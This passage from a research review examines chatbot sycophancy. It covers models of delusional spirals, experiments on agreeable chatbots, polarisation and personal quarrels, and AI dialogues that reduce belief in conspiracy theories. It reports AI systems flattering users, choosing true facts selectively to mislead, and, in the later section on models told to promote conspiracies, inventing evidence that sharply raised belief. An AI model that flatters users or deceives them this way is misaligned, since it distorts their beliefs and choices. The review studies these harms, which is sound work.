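| No instructions on how to choose (default GPT-5.1) | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

A fifth group used a chatbot that was instructed to be enthusiastic and validating but not told which sequences to show. In that group, 11.8% found the rule.

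The default chatbot had much the same effect as one instructed to confirm people's guesses. People who saw random sequences found the rule far more often, although most still failed. Their confidence fell sharply, which suggests that many learned their guess was wrong without learning what was right. Moving from a false belief to no firm belief is progress, but counting right answers doesn't measure it.

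The study had no group that worked without AI, so it cannot show that GPT-5.1 made people worse at the puzzle than they would have been alone. In the original 1960 version of the puzzle, people proposed their own sequences and overwhelmingly chose ones that fitted their guess. The default chatbot may have given participants the same kind of sequences they would have chosen themselves.

The experiment has other limitations. Discovery did not differ statistically significantly between sequences that fitted people's guesses and sequences that contradicted them. In the random group, 16.1% of people gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those who saw only sequences that fitted their guess. Participants' guesses were also only minutes old, unlike a long-held false belief.

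### How a rational user could spiral

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) set out to explain a more extreme outcome, in which long conversations with chatbots leave people highly confident of outlandish beliefs. A support group, the Human Line Project, has documented almost 300 such cases. The paper describes Eugene Torres, an accountant who began using a chatbot for office work in early 2025 and within weeks believed he was trapped in a false universe.

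Their model concerns a single fact, such as whether vaccines are safe, and a user who starts at 50%. Each round of the conversation has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, choosing each side as often as they believe it.
2. The chatbot privately sees two pieces of evidence, each of which has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth.
3. The chatbot reports one piece. If it is impartial in that round, it picks one at random and reports it truthfully. If it is sycophantic, it makes whichever claim best supports the opinion the user has just stated, true or not.
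4. The user updates by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the chatbot is always impartial.

Chandra and colleagues define a "catastrophic delusional spiral" as a conversation in which the user becomes at least 99% confident of the false answer within 100 rounds. Each report multiplies the odds of the answer it supports by 1.5, so a user needs to hear only 12 more reports for the false answer than against it to pass 99%.

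One study simulated 10,000 conversations at each level of chatbot sycophancy and measured how often users spiralled into certainty about a falsehood. Spirals were very rare when the chatbot was always impartial (the simulation's settings imply a rate below 1%) and significantly more common when it was sycophantic in only 10% of rounds. When it was always sycophantic, half of all users spiralled. In that case the replies contain no information about the world, and users become sure of the truth or the falsehood depending on which they happened to say early on.

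False claims explain only part of the result. A chatbot that made random claims instead of flattering ones also caused some spirals, but fewer at every level, because its mistakes did not build on what the user had just said.

Chandra and colleagues then tried a chatbot that could report only true evidence. Spirals became less common, but their frequency still rose with sycophancy, because a chatbot with two pieces of evidence can choose which to report. Each piece has only a 40% chance of supporting the false answer, but there is a 64% chance that at least one of them does, and an always sycophantic chatbot will report that one to a user who states the false opinion. With ten pieces to choose from, the chance would be above 99%, and a real assistant can choose from far more than ten facts.

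Warning users about sycophancy made them spiral much less. A warned user knows exactly how a sycophantic chatbot behaves but has to work out during the conversation how often it behaves that way. When the chatbot was sycophantic in 60% of rounds or more, warned users soon noticed and stopped trusting it, so spirals became rarer again. But when it was sycophantic in 10–50% of rounds, spirals were still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot. Such a chatbot is often informative, so it makes sense to give its replies some weight, but the user cannot tell which ones are flattering. Combining the warning with the truthful chatbot did not remove the effect either. Warned users were more vulnerable to selected truths than to invented claims, probably because selection is harder to detect.

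The remaining risk for warned users is small, however. Someone who reasons correctly and understands how the chatbot works can be 99% sure of something false in at most about 1% of conversations, averaged over the levels of sycophancy they consider possible. The high rates apply only to users who reason perfectly but wrongly assume that the chatbot is impartial. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that some of the increases are small, but point out that even 0.1% of a billion users is a million people.

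Chat logs from real delusional spirals are consistent with a feedback loop between user and chatbot. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) describes about 391,000 messages from 19 people's chatbot conversations. Many of these people came to believe pseudoscientific theories or that chatbots were conscious. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026), which appears to analyse the same logs, reports that chatbots endorsed delusions in 28.6% of their messages and users in 15.3% of theirs. A statistical model in which each side influenced the other fitted the logs better than one in which the chatbot had no influence on the user. Because the sample consists of people whose conversations went badly, it cannot show how often such spirals occur.

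### Users who expect flattery

Conlon and Schwardmann describe a model in which sycophancy does much less damage. Two users start with different estimates of some quantity. The assistant has its own imperfect estimate, and shifts it by a fixed amount towards each user's side before reporting it. Users know that assistants do this, so they subtract the shift they expect and average what remains with their own estimate. If *w* is the weight they give to the advice, then

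change in the gap = *w* × [2 × (actual shift − expected shift) − original gap]

Suppose one person thinks 60% of patients recover after an operation and another thinks 40% do. The assistant's own estimate is 50%, and each user gives its advice and their own estimate equal weight. The table shows the results for different amounts of flattery.

| Actual shift | Expected shift | What the assistant reports | Final estimates | Gap (from 20 points) |
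|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 10 points | 60% and 40% | 55% and 45% | 10 points |
| 10 points | 0 | 60% and 40% | 60% and 40% | 20 points |
| 15 points | 0 | 65% and 35% | 62.5% and 37.5% | 25 points |

In the first row, the assistant tells both people exactly what they already think, but they still move closer together. The person who said 60% reasons that a flattering assistant would have reported more than 60% if its own estimate had been that high. In the second row, users take the flattery at face value and learn nothing. The gap widens only in the third row, because the unexpected part of the shift is more than half the original gap.

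Flattery makes no difference on average to users who know how much to expect. But if it varies unpredictably, they have reason to give the assistant's advice less weight, so they converge less. Users who underestimate the flattery also converge less.

### Where the models disagree

The main assumptions are easier to compare side by side.

| | Batista and Griffiths | Chandra and colleagues, unwarned user | Chandra and colleagues, warned user | Conlon and Schwardmann |
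|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a sycophantic reply still reflect the truth? | No | Not if the chatbot can invent claims; partly if it can't | Same as for the unwarned user | Yes, with a shift added |
| Does the user expect sycophancy? | No | No | Yes, but not how much | Yes, and is right on average |
| Length | Repeated exchanges | Up to 100 rounds | Up to 100 rounds | One reply |
| Result | More confidence, no more accuracy | Up to half of users spiral | Few users spiral | Users converge |

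The most important difference between flattering replies is whether they still contain information about the truth. If an assistant adds ten points to every estimate, a user can subtract them. But if it would have said the same thing whatever the facts were, even a perfectly rational user can learn nothing from the reply. Real assistants probably do some of each. An assistant that says "there is some evidence for this, but most large trials found no effect" is polite and still gives the user what they need, but it would fail to do so if it left out the trials.

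It is also unclear how well people allow for flattery. In the experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants trusted a sycophantic AI more than a non-sycophantic one and rated its answers more highly, which suggests they did not see through the flattery. But in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, frequent AI users converged more than others, which would fit with people learning from experience how much flattery to discount. This is only a correlation, and frequent users may differ in other ways. Awareness of flattery also does not always help people resist it. According to Chandra and colleagues, Torres came to suspect that his chatbot was flattering him but continued to spiral.

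The length of the conversation also matters. Users in Conlon and Schwardmann's model get a single reply, so a small error in how much flattery they expect stays small. In a long conversation, the same error can affect what the user says next and how the assistant replies. Their model may be a better guide to a quick question about a pension, while the other two may be better guides to weeks of conversation about a theory of the universe.

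### Accuracy gaps and confidence gaps

None of these models directly compares how often informed and misinformed users are right. The simple adviser model from the start can do so with one change. Suppose that with probability *s* the assistant merely echoes the user's answer, and otherwise gives its own. An echo changes nobody's answer, so the benefit rate and the harm rate both fall to (1 − *s*) times what they were. If *t* is the user's reliance, the accuracy gap is multiplied by

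1 − *t*(1 − *s*)

instead of 1 − *t*. Take two groups that start at 80% and 40%, with an assistant that is right 90% of the time when it gives its own answer and reliance of 0.5. Without echoing, the gap falls from 40 points to 20. If the assistant echoes users half the time, the gap falls only to 30. Echoing slows the narrowing but cannot widen the gap as long as the assistant echoes both groups equally often.

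An assistant can widen the gap only if it echoes the weaker group much more often than the stronger one. In this example, an assistant that never echoed the stronger group would have to echo the weaker one more than 80% of the time to widen the gap.

An assistant that echoes all users equally often still harms misinformed users more. On a single question, echoing protects an informed user from bad advice, but it mostly keeps good advice from a misinformed user. With the same numbers, echoing half the time raises the share of informed users who end up right from 95% to 97.5% but cuts the share of misinformed users who do from 45% to 22.5%.

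People's confidence can diverge even when their accuracy doesn't change. Suppose two people are each 60% sure of opposite answers, and an assistant they believe to be right 75% of the time agrees with both of them. If they treat its agreement as independent evidence, both become 82% sure. If they know it echoes people half the time, they should become only 68% sure.

But the extra confidence can affect accuracy later. Suppose the person who is wrong then hears the right answer from another source that is also right 75% of the time. They should change their mind if they are 60% or 68% sure of their answer, but keep the false answer if they are 82% sure, because they then think they are more likely to be right than the source.

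## What agreeable assistants do to people's choices and opinions

Experiments with real people show how much the effects of flattery predicted by formal models occur in practice. In one large experiment, an ordinary chatbot mostly supported whatever people were already inclined to do, yet people who leaned in opposite directions ended up closer together. In experiments on politics and personal quarrels, agreeable chatbots made people surer of themselves. Differences in what each team compared explain much of the conflict between these findings.

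### Thirty decisions, with and without a chatbot

Conlon and Schwardmann recruited 1,510 US adults in March 2026 and gave each ten decisions from a set of 30. The decisions included dividing $1,000 between a savings account and a stock fund, choosing how much of $3 to give to a stranger, estimating a tax bill, and rating a policy that would raise both incomes and prices. Most decisions involved real money. The tasks came from an earlier study by other researchers, so Conlon and Schwardmann had less room to pick ones that would favour a particular result.

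Participants first said which way they were leaning, such as giving the stranger a little or a lot. The researchers then randomly assigned them to decide without a chatbot, to talk to an ordinary chatbot, or to talk to a more sycophantic one. Each person did three or four tasks under each condition. Both chatbots ran on GPT-5.2 or GPT-4o, and the more sycophantic one differed only in having an extra instruction to help people "feel confident in the way they're leaning". Conversations lasted about three minutes and began with a ready-made message stating the user's leaning. Only about 14% of users edited that message.

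The ordinary chatbot still favoured the user's side, even though it had no instruction to agree. The researchers had an AI model check each conversation against a list of 201 points that could be made for or against the options. Human raters agreed with the model's judgements 79% of the time and with each other 73%.

| | Ordinary chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| How much likelier it was to raise a point that supported the user's leaning | 29 percentage points | 59 percentage points |
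| Share of its points that supported the user | 62% | 77% |
| Change in the gap between choices | −0.22 standard deviations | −0.03 (not significant) |
| Change in the gap in confidence | −0.07 | +0.12 |

The last two rows compare each chatbot with no chat. Without a chat, the choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions were 1.03 standard deviations apart. The ordinary chatbot closed about a fifth of this gap, and both sides moved by similar amounts. The estimates showed convergence in 25 of the 30 tasks, but only ten of these were significant even at a lenient threshold (p < 0.10). At the same threshold, choices diverged in one task, which asked how much people would pay for coffee.

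The more sycophantic chatbot left people's choices about as far apart as they would have been without any chat. But it pushed their beliefs further apart by making them more confident that the right choice was on the side they had first favoured.

Few researchers had predicted the convergence. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 specialists in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, and 82.3% expected the ordinary chatbot to push choices apart. Only 10.0% expected convergence as large as the experiment found. However, respondents read an explanation of sycophancy and were told to assume the chatbot was sycophantic, which may have led some to expect more harm than they otherwise would have.

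A chatbot that merely confused people could also narrow the gap, because random answers tend to pull both groups towards the middle. This is a particular risk in the three tasks with only two options. When the researchers replaced choices in those tasks with ratings of certainty, the estimated convergence fell from 0.21 to 0.13 standard deviations. The smaller estimate is probably safer. Confusion is unlikely to explain the remaining convergence, because the chatbot also made people more accurate on questions with a correct answer.

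The content of the conversations seems to have mattered more than their tone. Choices converged more when the chatbot raised a larger share of opposing points or stated more checkable facts. Flattery was the weakest predictor among the three measures of sycophancy, and choices did not converge more after longer chats. These are correlations, but they fit the difference between the two chatbots. On a straight line through the two chatbots' averages, choices would start to diverge once about 80% of an assistant's points supported the user.

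Few assistants seem to be that one-sided. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. On average, every model raised more supporting than opposing points, but nearly three-quarters were less sycophantic than the experiment's ordinary chatbot, and none was as sycophantic as its more sycophantic one. Sycophancy has shown no significant trend since the start of 2024. The comparison covered only each model's first reply, so a model that gives way when a user insists could have looked balanced.

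People who used AI at least weekly converged by 0.26 standard deviations after talking to the ordinary chatbot, compared with 0.10 for everyone else. Frequent users may be better at discounting flattery, or they may have given the advice more weight because they found the conversations considerably more useful.

### Whether people on the wrong side gained

A leaning is weaker than a false belief, and only seven of the 30 tasks had a correct answer. On those seven, the ordinary chatbot reduced people's average error by 0.12 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann do not report this gain separately for people who initially leaned toward the wrong answer, so the experiment does not show whether misinformed users benefited more than informed ones.

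In one of the seven tasks, for example, participants estimated the probability that a red marble came from the Red Bag, where 60% of the marbles were red, rather than the Blue Bag, where 40% were. The Blue Bag was twice as likely to be chosen, so the right answer is 43%. Someone who started out thinking the marble probably came from the Red Bag was therefore wrong.

Suppose people who lean towards the Red Bag would answer 70% without a chat, and people who lean towards the Blue Bag would answer 35%. The table gives two invented outcomes.

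| | Lean towards Red Bag | Lean towards Blue Bag | Gap | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No chat | 70% | 35% | 35 points | 17.5 points |
| Both groups improve | 60% | 40% | 20 points | 10 points |
| One group improves and the other gets worse | 55% | 53% | 2 points | 11 points |

In both outcomes, choices converge and the average error falls. But in the last row, people who began on the right side end up further from the truth than they would have been alone. The published averages fit either pattern. The researchers recorded each person's leaning and final answer, so their data could probably show which one occurred.

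Both chatbots also made people more certain that they had chosen well. On the 23 tasks without a correct answer, the more sycophantic chatbot raised certainty by 0.20 standard deviations and the ordinary one by 0.13. On the seven tasks with a correct answer, both raised certainty by about the same amount, even though the more sycophantic chatbot's effect on accuracy was smaller and less certain.

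*Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) gives more direct evidence about users with mistaken ideas. Novices tried to fix faulty machine-learning programs with an assistant's help. A highly sycophantic assistant could reinforce their misconceptions and led them to rely on it too much, and they performed poorly. Most said they had not noticed the sycophancy. Sycophancy may be especially harmful in debugging, which takes many steps, because if the assistant endorses a wrong diagnosis at the start, the user can spend the rest of the session trying to fix the wrong part of the program.

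### Political opinions

People may defend a view on a political issue such as abortion more stubbornly than a guess about marbles. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which a total of 3,285 people had short chatbot conversations, most of them about a political issue.

In the first experiment described in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026), 1,083 Americans rated their support for gun control and how certain they were, talked to GPT-4o, and then answered the same questions again. Some talked to the ordinary model, some to a version that affirmed their view, and some to a version that questioned it. A control group talked to the chatbot about owning cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and added abortion, immigration and universal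 healthcare. The third used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini.

The sycophantic chatbots made attitudes more extreme and more certain, while the disagreeable ones did the reverse. Iyer (2025) reports in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* that the sycophantic chatbot increased extremity by 2.68 percentage points and certainty by 4.04, and the disagreeable chatbot reduced extremity by 2.28. Two people on opposite sides who each moved 2.68 points further from neutral would end up about 5.4 points further apart. The ordinary GPT-4o did not significantly increase extremity, although the researchers had predicted that it would.

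The third experiment separated the effects of facts and validation by having some chatbots support or challenge people with facts and others do so without them. Sycophantic and disagreeable chatbots differed in their effect on how extreme people's opinions were only when they gave facts. Validation mainly made conversations more enjoyable. This agrees with the evidence from the 30 decisions that one-sided content influences people more than praise does.

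Participants saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased, which suggests that people don't routinely see through flattery and discount it. A compliment is easy to recognise, but a user who reads three true facts in favour of gun control can't tell from the answer how many opposing facts the chatbot left out.

These experiments are good evidence that a chatbot set up to agree can push political opponents slightly further apart. But a more extreme opinion is not necessarily less accurate. How strictly a country should control guns depends partly on values, and the experiments did not score answers as right or wrong. They therefore don't show that an agreeable chatbot widens the accuracy gap between informed and misinformed users.

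### Personal conflicts

Some of the largest effects come from a study of quarrels, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (*Science*, March 2026). Cheng, Lee and colleagues first measured how often 11 AI models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. They tested the models on 11,587 messages, including ordinary requests for advice, descriptions of harmful or dishonest acts, and posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute.

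The models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This appears to be a difference in percentage points, since it matches the average of the three results: 48 for advice, 47 for harmful acts and 51 for the Reddit posts. The researchers picked only Reddit posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, so the human approval rate for these posts was zero and the models could differ from people only by being more lenient. The result is strong evidence that models often excuse bad behaviour, but it does not measure how often they blame someone who has done nothing wrong.

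The researchers then tested the effect of such replies on 2,405 people. About 1,600 of them imagined being in one of four disputes, each based on a post whose author forum users had condemned, and read a reply that endorsed or criticised their behaviour. The other 800 discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight turns with an affirming or a critical chatbot. Everyone then used seven-point scales to rate how much they thought they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship.

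| Affirming AI compared with critical AI | Felt more in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, 804 people | +2.04 points | −1.45 points |
| Imagined conflict, 801 people | +1.53 points | −1.03 points |
| Own conflict, 800 people | +1.04 points | −0.49 points |

When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% apologised or admitted fault after criticism, compared with 50% after affirmation. A warmer tone did not significantly change people's judgements, and neither did telling them the reply came from a human.

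These experiments come closer than the political ones to testing people who are wrong. In the imagined disputes, a crowd had already judged the behaviour wrong, so participants who came to feel more in the right moved away from the crowd's judgment. But reasonable people can disagree with that judgment, because it concerns manners and fairness. In the real conflicts, nobody had established who was at fault, and some participants may have been right to stop apologising.

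### How far the comparison explains the results

The experiments on quarrels had no neutral chatbot and no group without AI, so we can't separate the effect of affirmation from that of criticism. In the conversations about real conflicts, people rated themselves about 5.2 out of 7 for being in the right after the chatbot affirmed them and 4.2 after it criticized them. If they would have said 4.2 without a chatbot, affirmation caused the whole difference, but if they would have said 5, affirmation added only 0.2 points and criticism took away 0.8.

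In a later study, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 1,099 people discuss conflicts with a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot. After one conversation, those who used the sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person more, or take that person's perspective less, than those who used the neutral one. This suggests that much of the earlier effect came from criticism making people reconsider. However, blaming the other person is not quite the same as feeling in the right. Cheng and colleagues also found that people often took neutral replies as quiet approval. If so, a neutral chatbot is slightly flattering too, and comparing against it underestimates the effect of flattery.

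The table sets out the main comparisons.

| Study | AI | Compared with | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Ordinary | No chat | Choices | Closer together |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Told to encourage | No chat | Choices | No significant change |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Told to encourage | No chat | Confidence in leaning | Further apart |
| Rathje and colleagues | Ordinary | Chat about pets | Political attitudes | No significant increase in extremity |
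| Rathje and colleagues | Told to affirm | Chat about pets | Political attitudes and certainty | More extreme, more certain |
| Cheng and colleagues | Affirming | Critical AI | Feeling in the right | Large increase |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Told to affirm | Neutral AI | Blame and perspective-taking | No harmful effect found |

An ordinary chatbot did not entrench people's views in the two experiments that compared it with no advice on the subject. The harmful effects appeared when researchers had made the chatbot more agreeable or compared it with one that criticised the user. The number puzzle also fits this pattern, because it used random evidence rather than no AI as the comparison.

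Ordinary chatbots may still do harm in personal disputes. Cheng and colleagues report that the affirming chatbot in their live conversations endorsed users about as often as leading commercial systems do. If ordinary assistants are that agreeable about quarrels, the chatbot instructed to affirm users is a fair stand-in for a real one. An assistant may be balanced enough about investments to bring users' opinions closer together and still take a user's side against a flatmate, because it has only the user's account of the quarrel but can draw on facts about investments that don't depend on the user.

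When assistants were instructed to be sycophantic, people's confidence and attitudes moved further apart, but their choices did not. A person can become surer that giving generously is right and still give the same $2. That extra confidence may still make the person harder to correct later.

The subject probably matters too, although the evidence is thin. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between moral tasks and others, but on the measure they used for this test, the convergence on moral tasks was only 0.07 standard deviations and too uncertain to distinguish from zero. They accept that sycophancy may have stronger effects where people's identities are involved, and few people build an identity around a moral choice like giving $3 to an anonymous stranger.

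Conversation length does not explain the conflicting findings. Almost all the conversations were short, and the largest effect on people's belief that they were in the right came from a single written reply. That reply concerned an imagined dispute, so people had no memories of their own to weigh against the AI's verdict.

### Whether people want more agreement

If users prefer flattery, companies have a reason to supply more of it. Here, too, users' preference depends on what the flattering chatbot is compared with. Rathje and colleagues found that people consistently preferred sycophantic chatbots to disagreeable ones. In Cheng and colleagues' study, people were 13% more likely to say they would return to an affirming AI than to a critical one. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, and 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. Those who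 chose it mostly said that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

In the 30-decision experiment, by contrast, people liked the more sycophantic chatbot very slightly less than the ordinary one. On five-point scales, they rated it 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable, and they were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again. There was no sign that they wanted more flattery. Since the ordinary chatbot was already agreeable, both sets of results would make sense if people like some validation and today's assistants provide about as much as they want. Researchers at the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy are testing how people respond to different levels of sycophancy in economic advice, which may show more precisely how much validation people want.

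Conlon and Schwardmann also found no evidence that people tend to seek AI advice on the decisions where it does least to make their choices more alike. Participants were more interested in a chat when the task was complex or had a correct answer, and less interested when it was moral. Chatbots can't flatter people on moral questions they never ask about, but people outside the experiment do ask chatbots about their quarrels.

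### Weeks and months of use

A conversation of a few minutes cannot show whether small changes add up. Ibrahim and colleagues ran a longer test with 1,364 US adults. Some had 12 conversations about personal matters over three weeks with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, and the rest had no chatbot. The researchers chose situations in which the user was considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship, so that uncritical support could do harm.

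Participants who used the sycophantic chatbot were more certain of their views than those who used the challenging one, but no more certain than those who used the neutral one. Their certainty did not rise from week to week, as it would have if each conversation had added to the effect of the last. The sycophantic chatbot also had no significant effect on intellectual humility or on how favourably people compared themselves with the average person. Rathje and colleagues, however, had found that one brief conversation with a sycophantic chatbot made these comparisons more favourable.

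Where people turned for advice did change. By the end, those with the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to consult it as friends and family. They were also less satisfied with their social lives than people with the neutral chatbot (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent no less time with others. In a separate experiment with 592 people, one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot left them feeling that they had already talked the problem through. Flattery could therefore indirectly protect a mistaken belief if people stop raising the subject with friends who would have disagreed, but the researchers did not test this.

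The three-week study may also have missed ways that flattery builds up. It wiped the chat history after each conversation, whereas many assistants now remember what users have told them. It also capped each session at 20 turns, and Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reports that Dana Calacci, who studies the social effects of AI at Pennsylvania State University, has found that sycophancy tends to get worse the longer people interact with a model. The study concerned personal problems, so it offers little evidence about people who discuss a false medical or political belief with an assistant every evening.

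Experiments that last months are also difficult because most people rarely discuss any one subject with an assistant. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) describes a field experiment with 3,160 people, some of whom were given an assistant that covertly argued for one side on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. In eight weeks, only 44% of the people given this assistant had even one conversation in which it argued for that side, and the average was 1.2 conversations per person. Although the experiment tested persuasion rather than flattery, a flattering assistant would have equally few chances to reinforce a typical user's false belief. Any effect of repetition would be concentrated among the few people who keep returning to the same idea, so an average over thousands of users could easily hide it.

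## How far chatbots correct people who believe false things

In several experiments, a short conversation with an AI made people less sure of a conspiracy theory, and in one of them the effect lasted at least two months. But the researchers had told the AI to argue against the theory, and an AI told to argue for one can be just as persuasive. Most people use assistants to look things up rather than to have their beliefs challenged, and chatbots seem to work about as well as search engines for that.

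### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Many psychologists thought that evidence could do little against conspiracy theories, because believing them seemed to meet needs such as a sense of control or belonging. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that earlier counterarguments had been too general. Two people may believe the same theory for different reasons, so a standard rebuttal may not address the evidence that convinced a particular person.

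In two experiments, researchers asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence for it. The AI model GPT-4 Turbo summarised each theory in a sentence, and participants rated it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The analysis excluded anyone whose rating was below 50. The researchers then randomly assigned people to one of two conversations with GPT-4 Turbo. In one, the AI was given the person's reasons and rating and argued against the theory for three rounds. In the other, it discussed something unrelated, such as whether cats or dogs make better pets. The conversations lasted 8.4 minutes on average, and participants knew they were talking to an AI.

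| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in belief after the AI argued against the theory | 21.4% | 19.4% |
| Fall in belief after an unrelated chat | 1.0% | 2.9% |
| Difference on the 100-point scale | 16.8 points | 12.3 points |

The unrelated chats show how much ratings would have fallen anyway. Since they barely fell, regression to the mean explains little of the result.

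However, most believers did not change sides. In the first experiment, 27.4% of those who heard the counterarguments ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4% of those who did not. If a rating above the midpoint counts as a wrong answer, the benefit rate was about 27%. The published figures imply that the average rating fell from roughly 82 to 65, so the average participant still thought the theory was more likely true than false.

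When Costello and colleagues asked participants in the first experiment about their belief again after ten days and after two months, the drop in belief had not significantly reversed. Even if everyone who missed the follow-up had returned to their original view, belief would still have been 12.7 points lower than in the comparison group.

In 2026 *Science*, which had published the study, formally warned readers about problems with its data. Phelan wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data in September 2026. The number of people in the main analysis fell from 2,190 to 2,044, but the drop in belief was still about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch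 (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*) that he and his students had reproduced the results in two experiments of their own. The main finding therefore looks sound, although some detailed figures given here come from the original article and may change slightly.

### People with the strongest beliefs

The chatbot's effect shrank as the theory became more important to a person's view of the world, but it did not consistently shrink as initial belief got stronger. Among people who rated their theory most important, belief fell by only 5.8 points more than in the comparison group, with a plausible range of 0.3 to 11.4.

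How confident someone is in a belief is different from how important it is to them. One person may be certain that the moon landing was a hoax but rarely think about it, while another may be less certain that an election was stolen but have marched in protest over it. Going by these results, the second person would be harder to persuade.

The AI still had some effect on people who might seem impossible to persuade. Belief fell by 9.1 points among those who accepted nearly all of 15 well-known conspiracy theories. It fell by 10.6 points for theories about fraud in the 2020 US election and by 11.8 for theories about COVID-19. People with more trust in AI and public institutions changed their minds more, which is unfortunate because conspiracy theorists often distrust institutions.

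Other experiments suggest that the result does not depend on one model or one kind of theory:

- *Just the facts* describes eight versions of the conversation, tested on 1,297 people. The effect held up in most of them.
- In *Short dialogues with AI reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet substantially reduced such beliefs among 1,224 US adults. People who had disliked Jews also came to view them more favourably.
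- *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* covers an experiment with 955 people. Its full title adds that the effect also appears when people take the AI for a human being.
- *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* concerns theories about the attempt to kill Donald Trump in July 2024. The researchers ran the experiment, with 789 people, within days of the shooting.

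*Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* (Uko, 2026) reports that researchers have shown chatbots can counter emerging conspiracy theories. This matters because a model's training data cannot cover very recent events.

All these experiments are limited because participants talked to the AI as part of a study, and researchers had instructed it to disagree with them. Costello and colleagues doubt that many committed believers would choose to have such a conversation. Someone who instead asks an assistant for more evidence of election fraud may get a different answer.

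### An AI that argues for the conspiracy

In the 2024 study, a professional fact-checker examined 128 of GPT-4 Turbo's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pennycook and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans to test whether an AI would be as persuasive arguing for a conspiracy theory as arguing against one. This time, participants chose a theory they were uncertain about, so they were closer to uninformed users than to misinformed ones. Their average starting belief in the first experiment was 55 out of 100. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true.

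The researchers randomly assigned each person to an AI that argued for the theory or one that argued against it. The table shows the average change in belief, in points.

| Model | Told to argue for the theory | Told to argue against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
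| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

One participant was unsure whether the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. After GPT-4o gave them invented evidence, their confidence in the theory rose from 49% to 99%.

OpenAI's safeguards made little difference. Ordinary GPT-4o tried to promote the theory in 97% of the conversations where the researchers told it to, the same rate as the version without safeguards. About 23% of its claims supporting the theories were false, compared with 4.5% of its claims against them.

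In the first experiment, participants rated the AI that promoted conspiracy theories as no more biased than the one that challenged such theories. They also thought the AI promoting them made stronger arguments and said it gave them more new information. The last rating makes sense, since an invented fact is bound to be new to the listener.

Instructing GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments cut its harmful effect on belief by roughly two-thirds and left its helpful effect almost unchanged. The harmful effect shrank partly because GPT-4o failed to promote the theory in about 15% of conversations, often starting to set out the facts and ending up arguing against it. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. When GPT-4o did argue for the theory, it was 64% as persuasive as without the instruction.

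The remaining effect came largely from facts that were true but misleading. For example, an AI can mention that a company profited from a disaster but leave out that dozens of its competitors did too. The model of delusional spirals also predicted that true facts could mislead people in this way.

GPT-5.2 resisted its instructions more than the other three new models did. The researchers had allowed all four to invent evidence, but GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in 62.5% of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote it, and refused outright in another 15.6%. Belief in the theories fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to persuade. Companies can evidently build a model that resists such instructions, but most had not done so at the time of the experiment.

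### Undoing the damage

After the conversation, the researchers told people in the misled group what had happened, and a second AI conversation rebutted the false claims. With the unsafeguarded GPT-4o, belief dropped by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. With the ordinary version, it ended 3.2 points below its starting level.

Misled people therefore finished slightly more sceptical of the theory than they began. But even after two conversations, their ratings had fallen less than half as much as those of people who heard the case against it from the start, whose ratings fell by 12.1 and 12.9 points.

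This correction also came under ideal conditions. It was immediate, addressed each false claim, and began with an admission that the AI had misled the participant. Outside an experiment, a user may hear the truth weeks later from someone who doesn't know what the AI claimed, or may never hear it.

### Whether truth has an advantage

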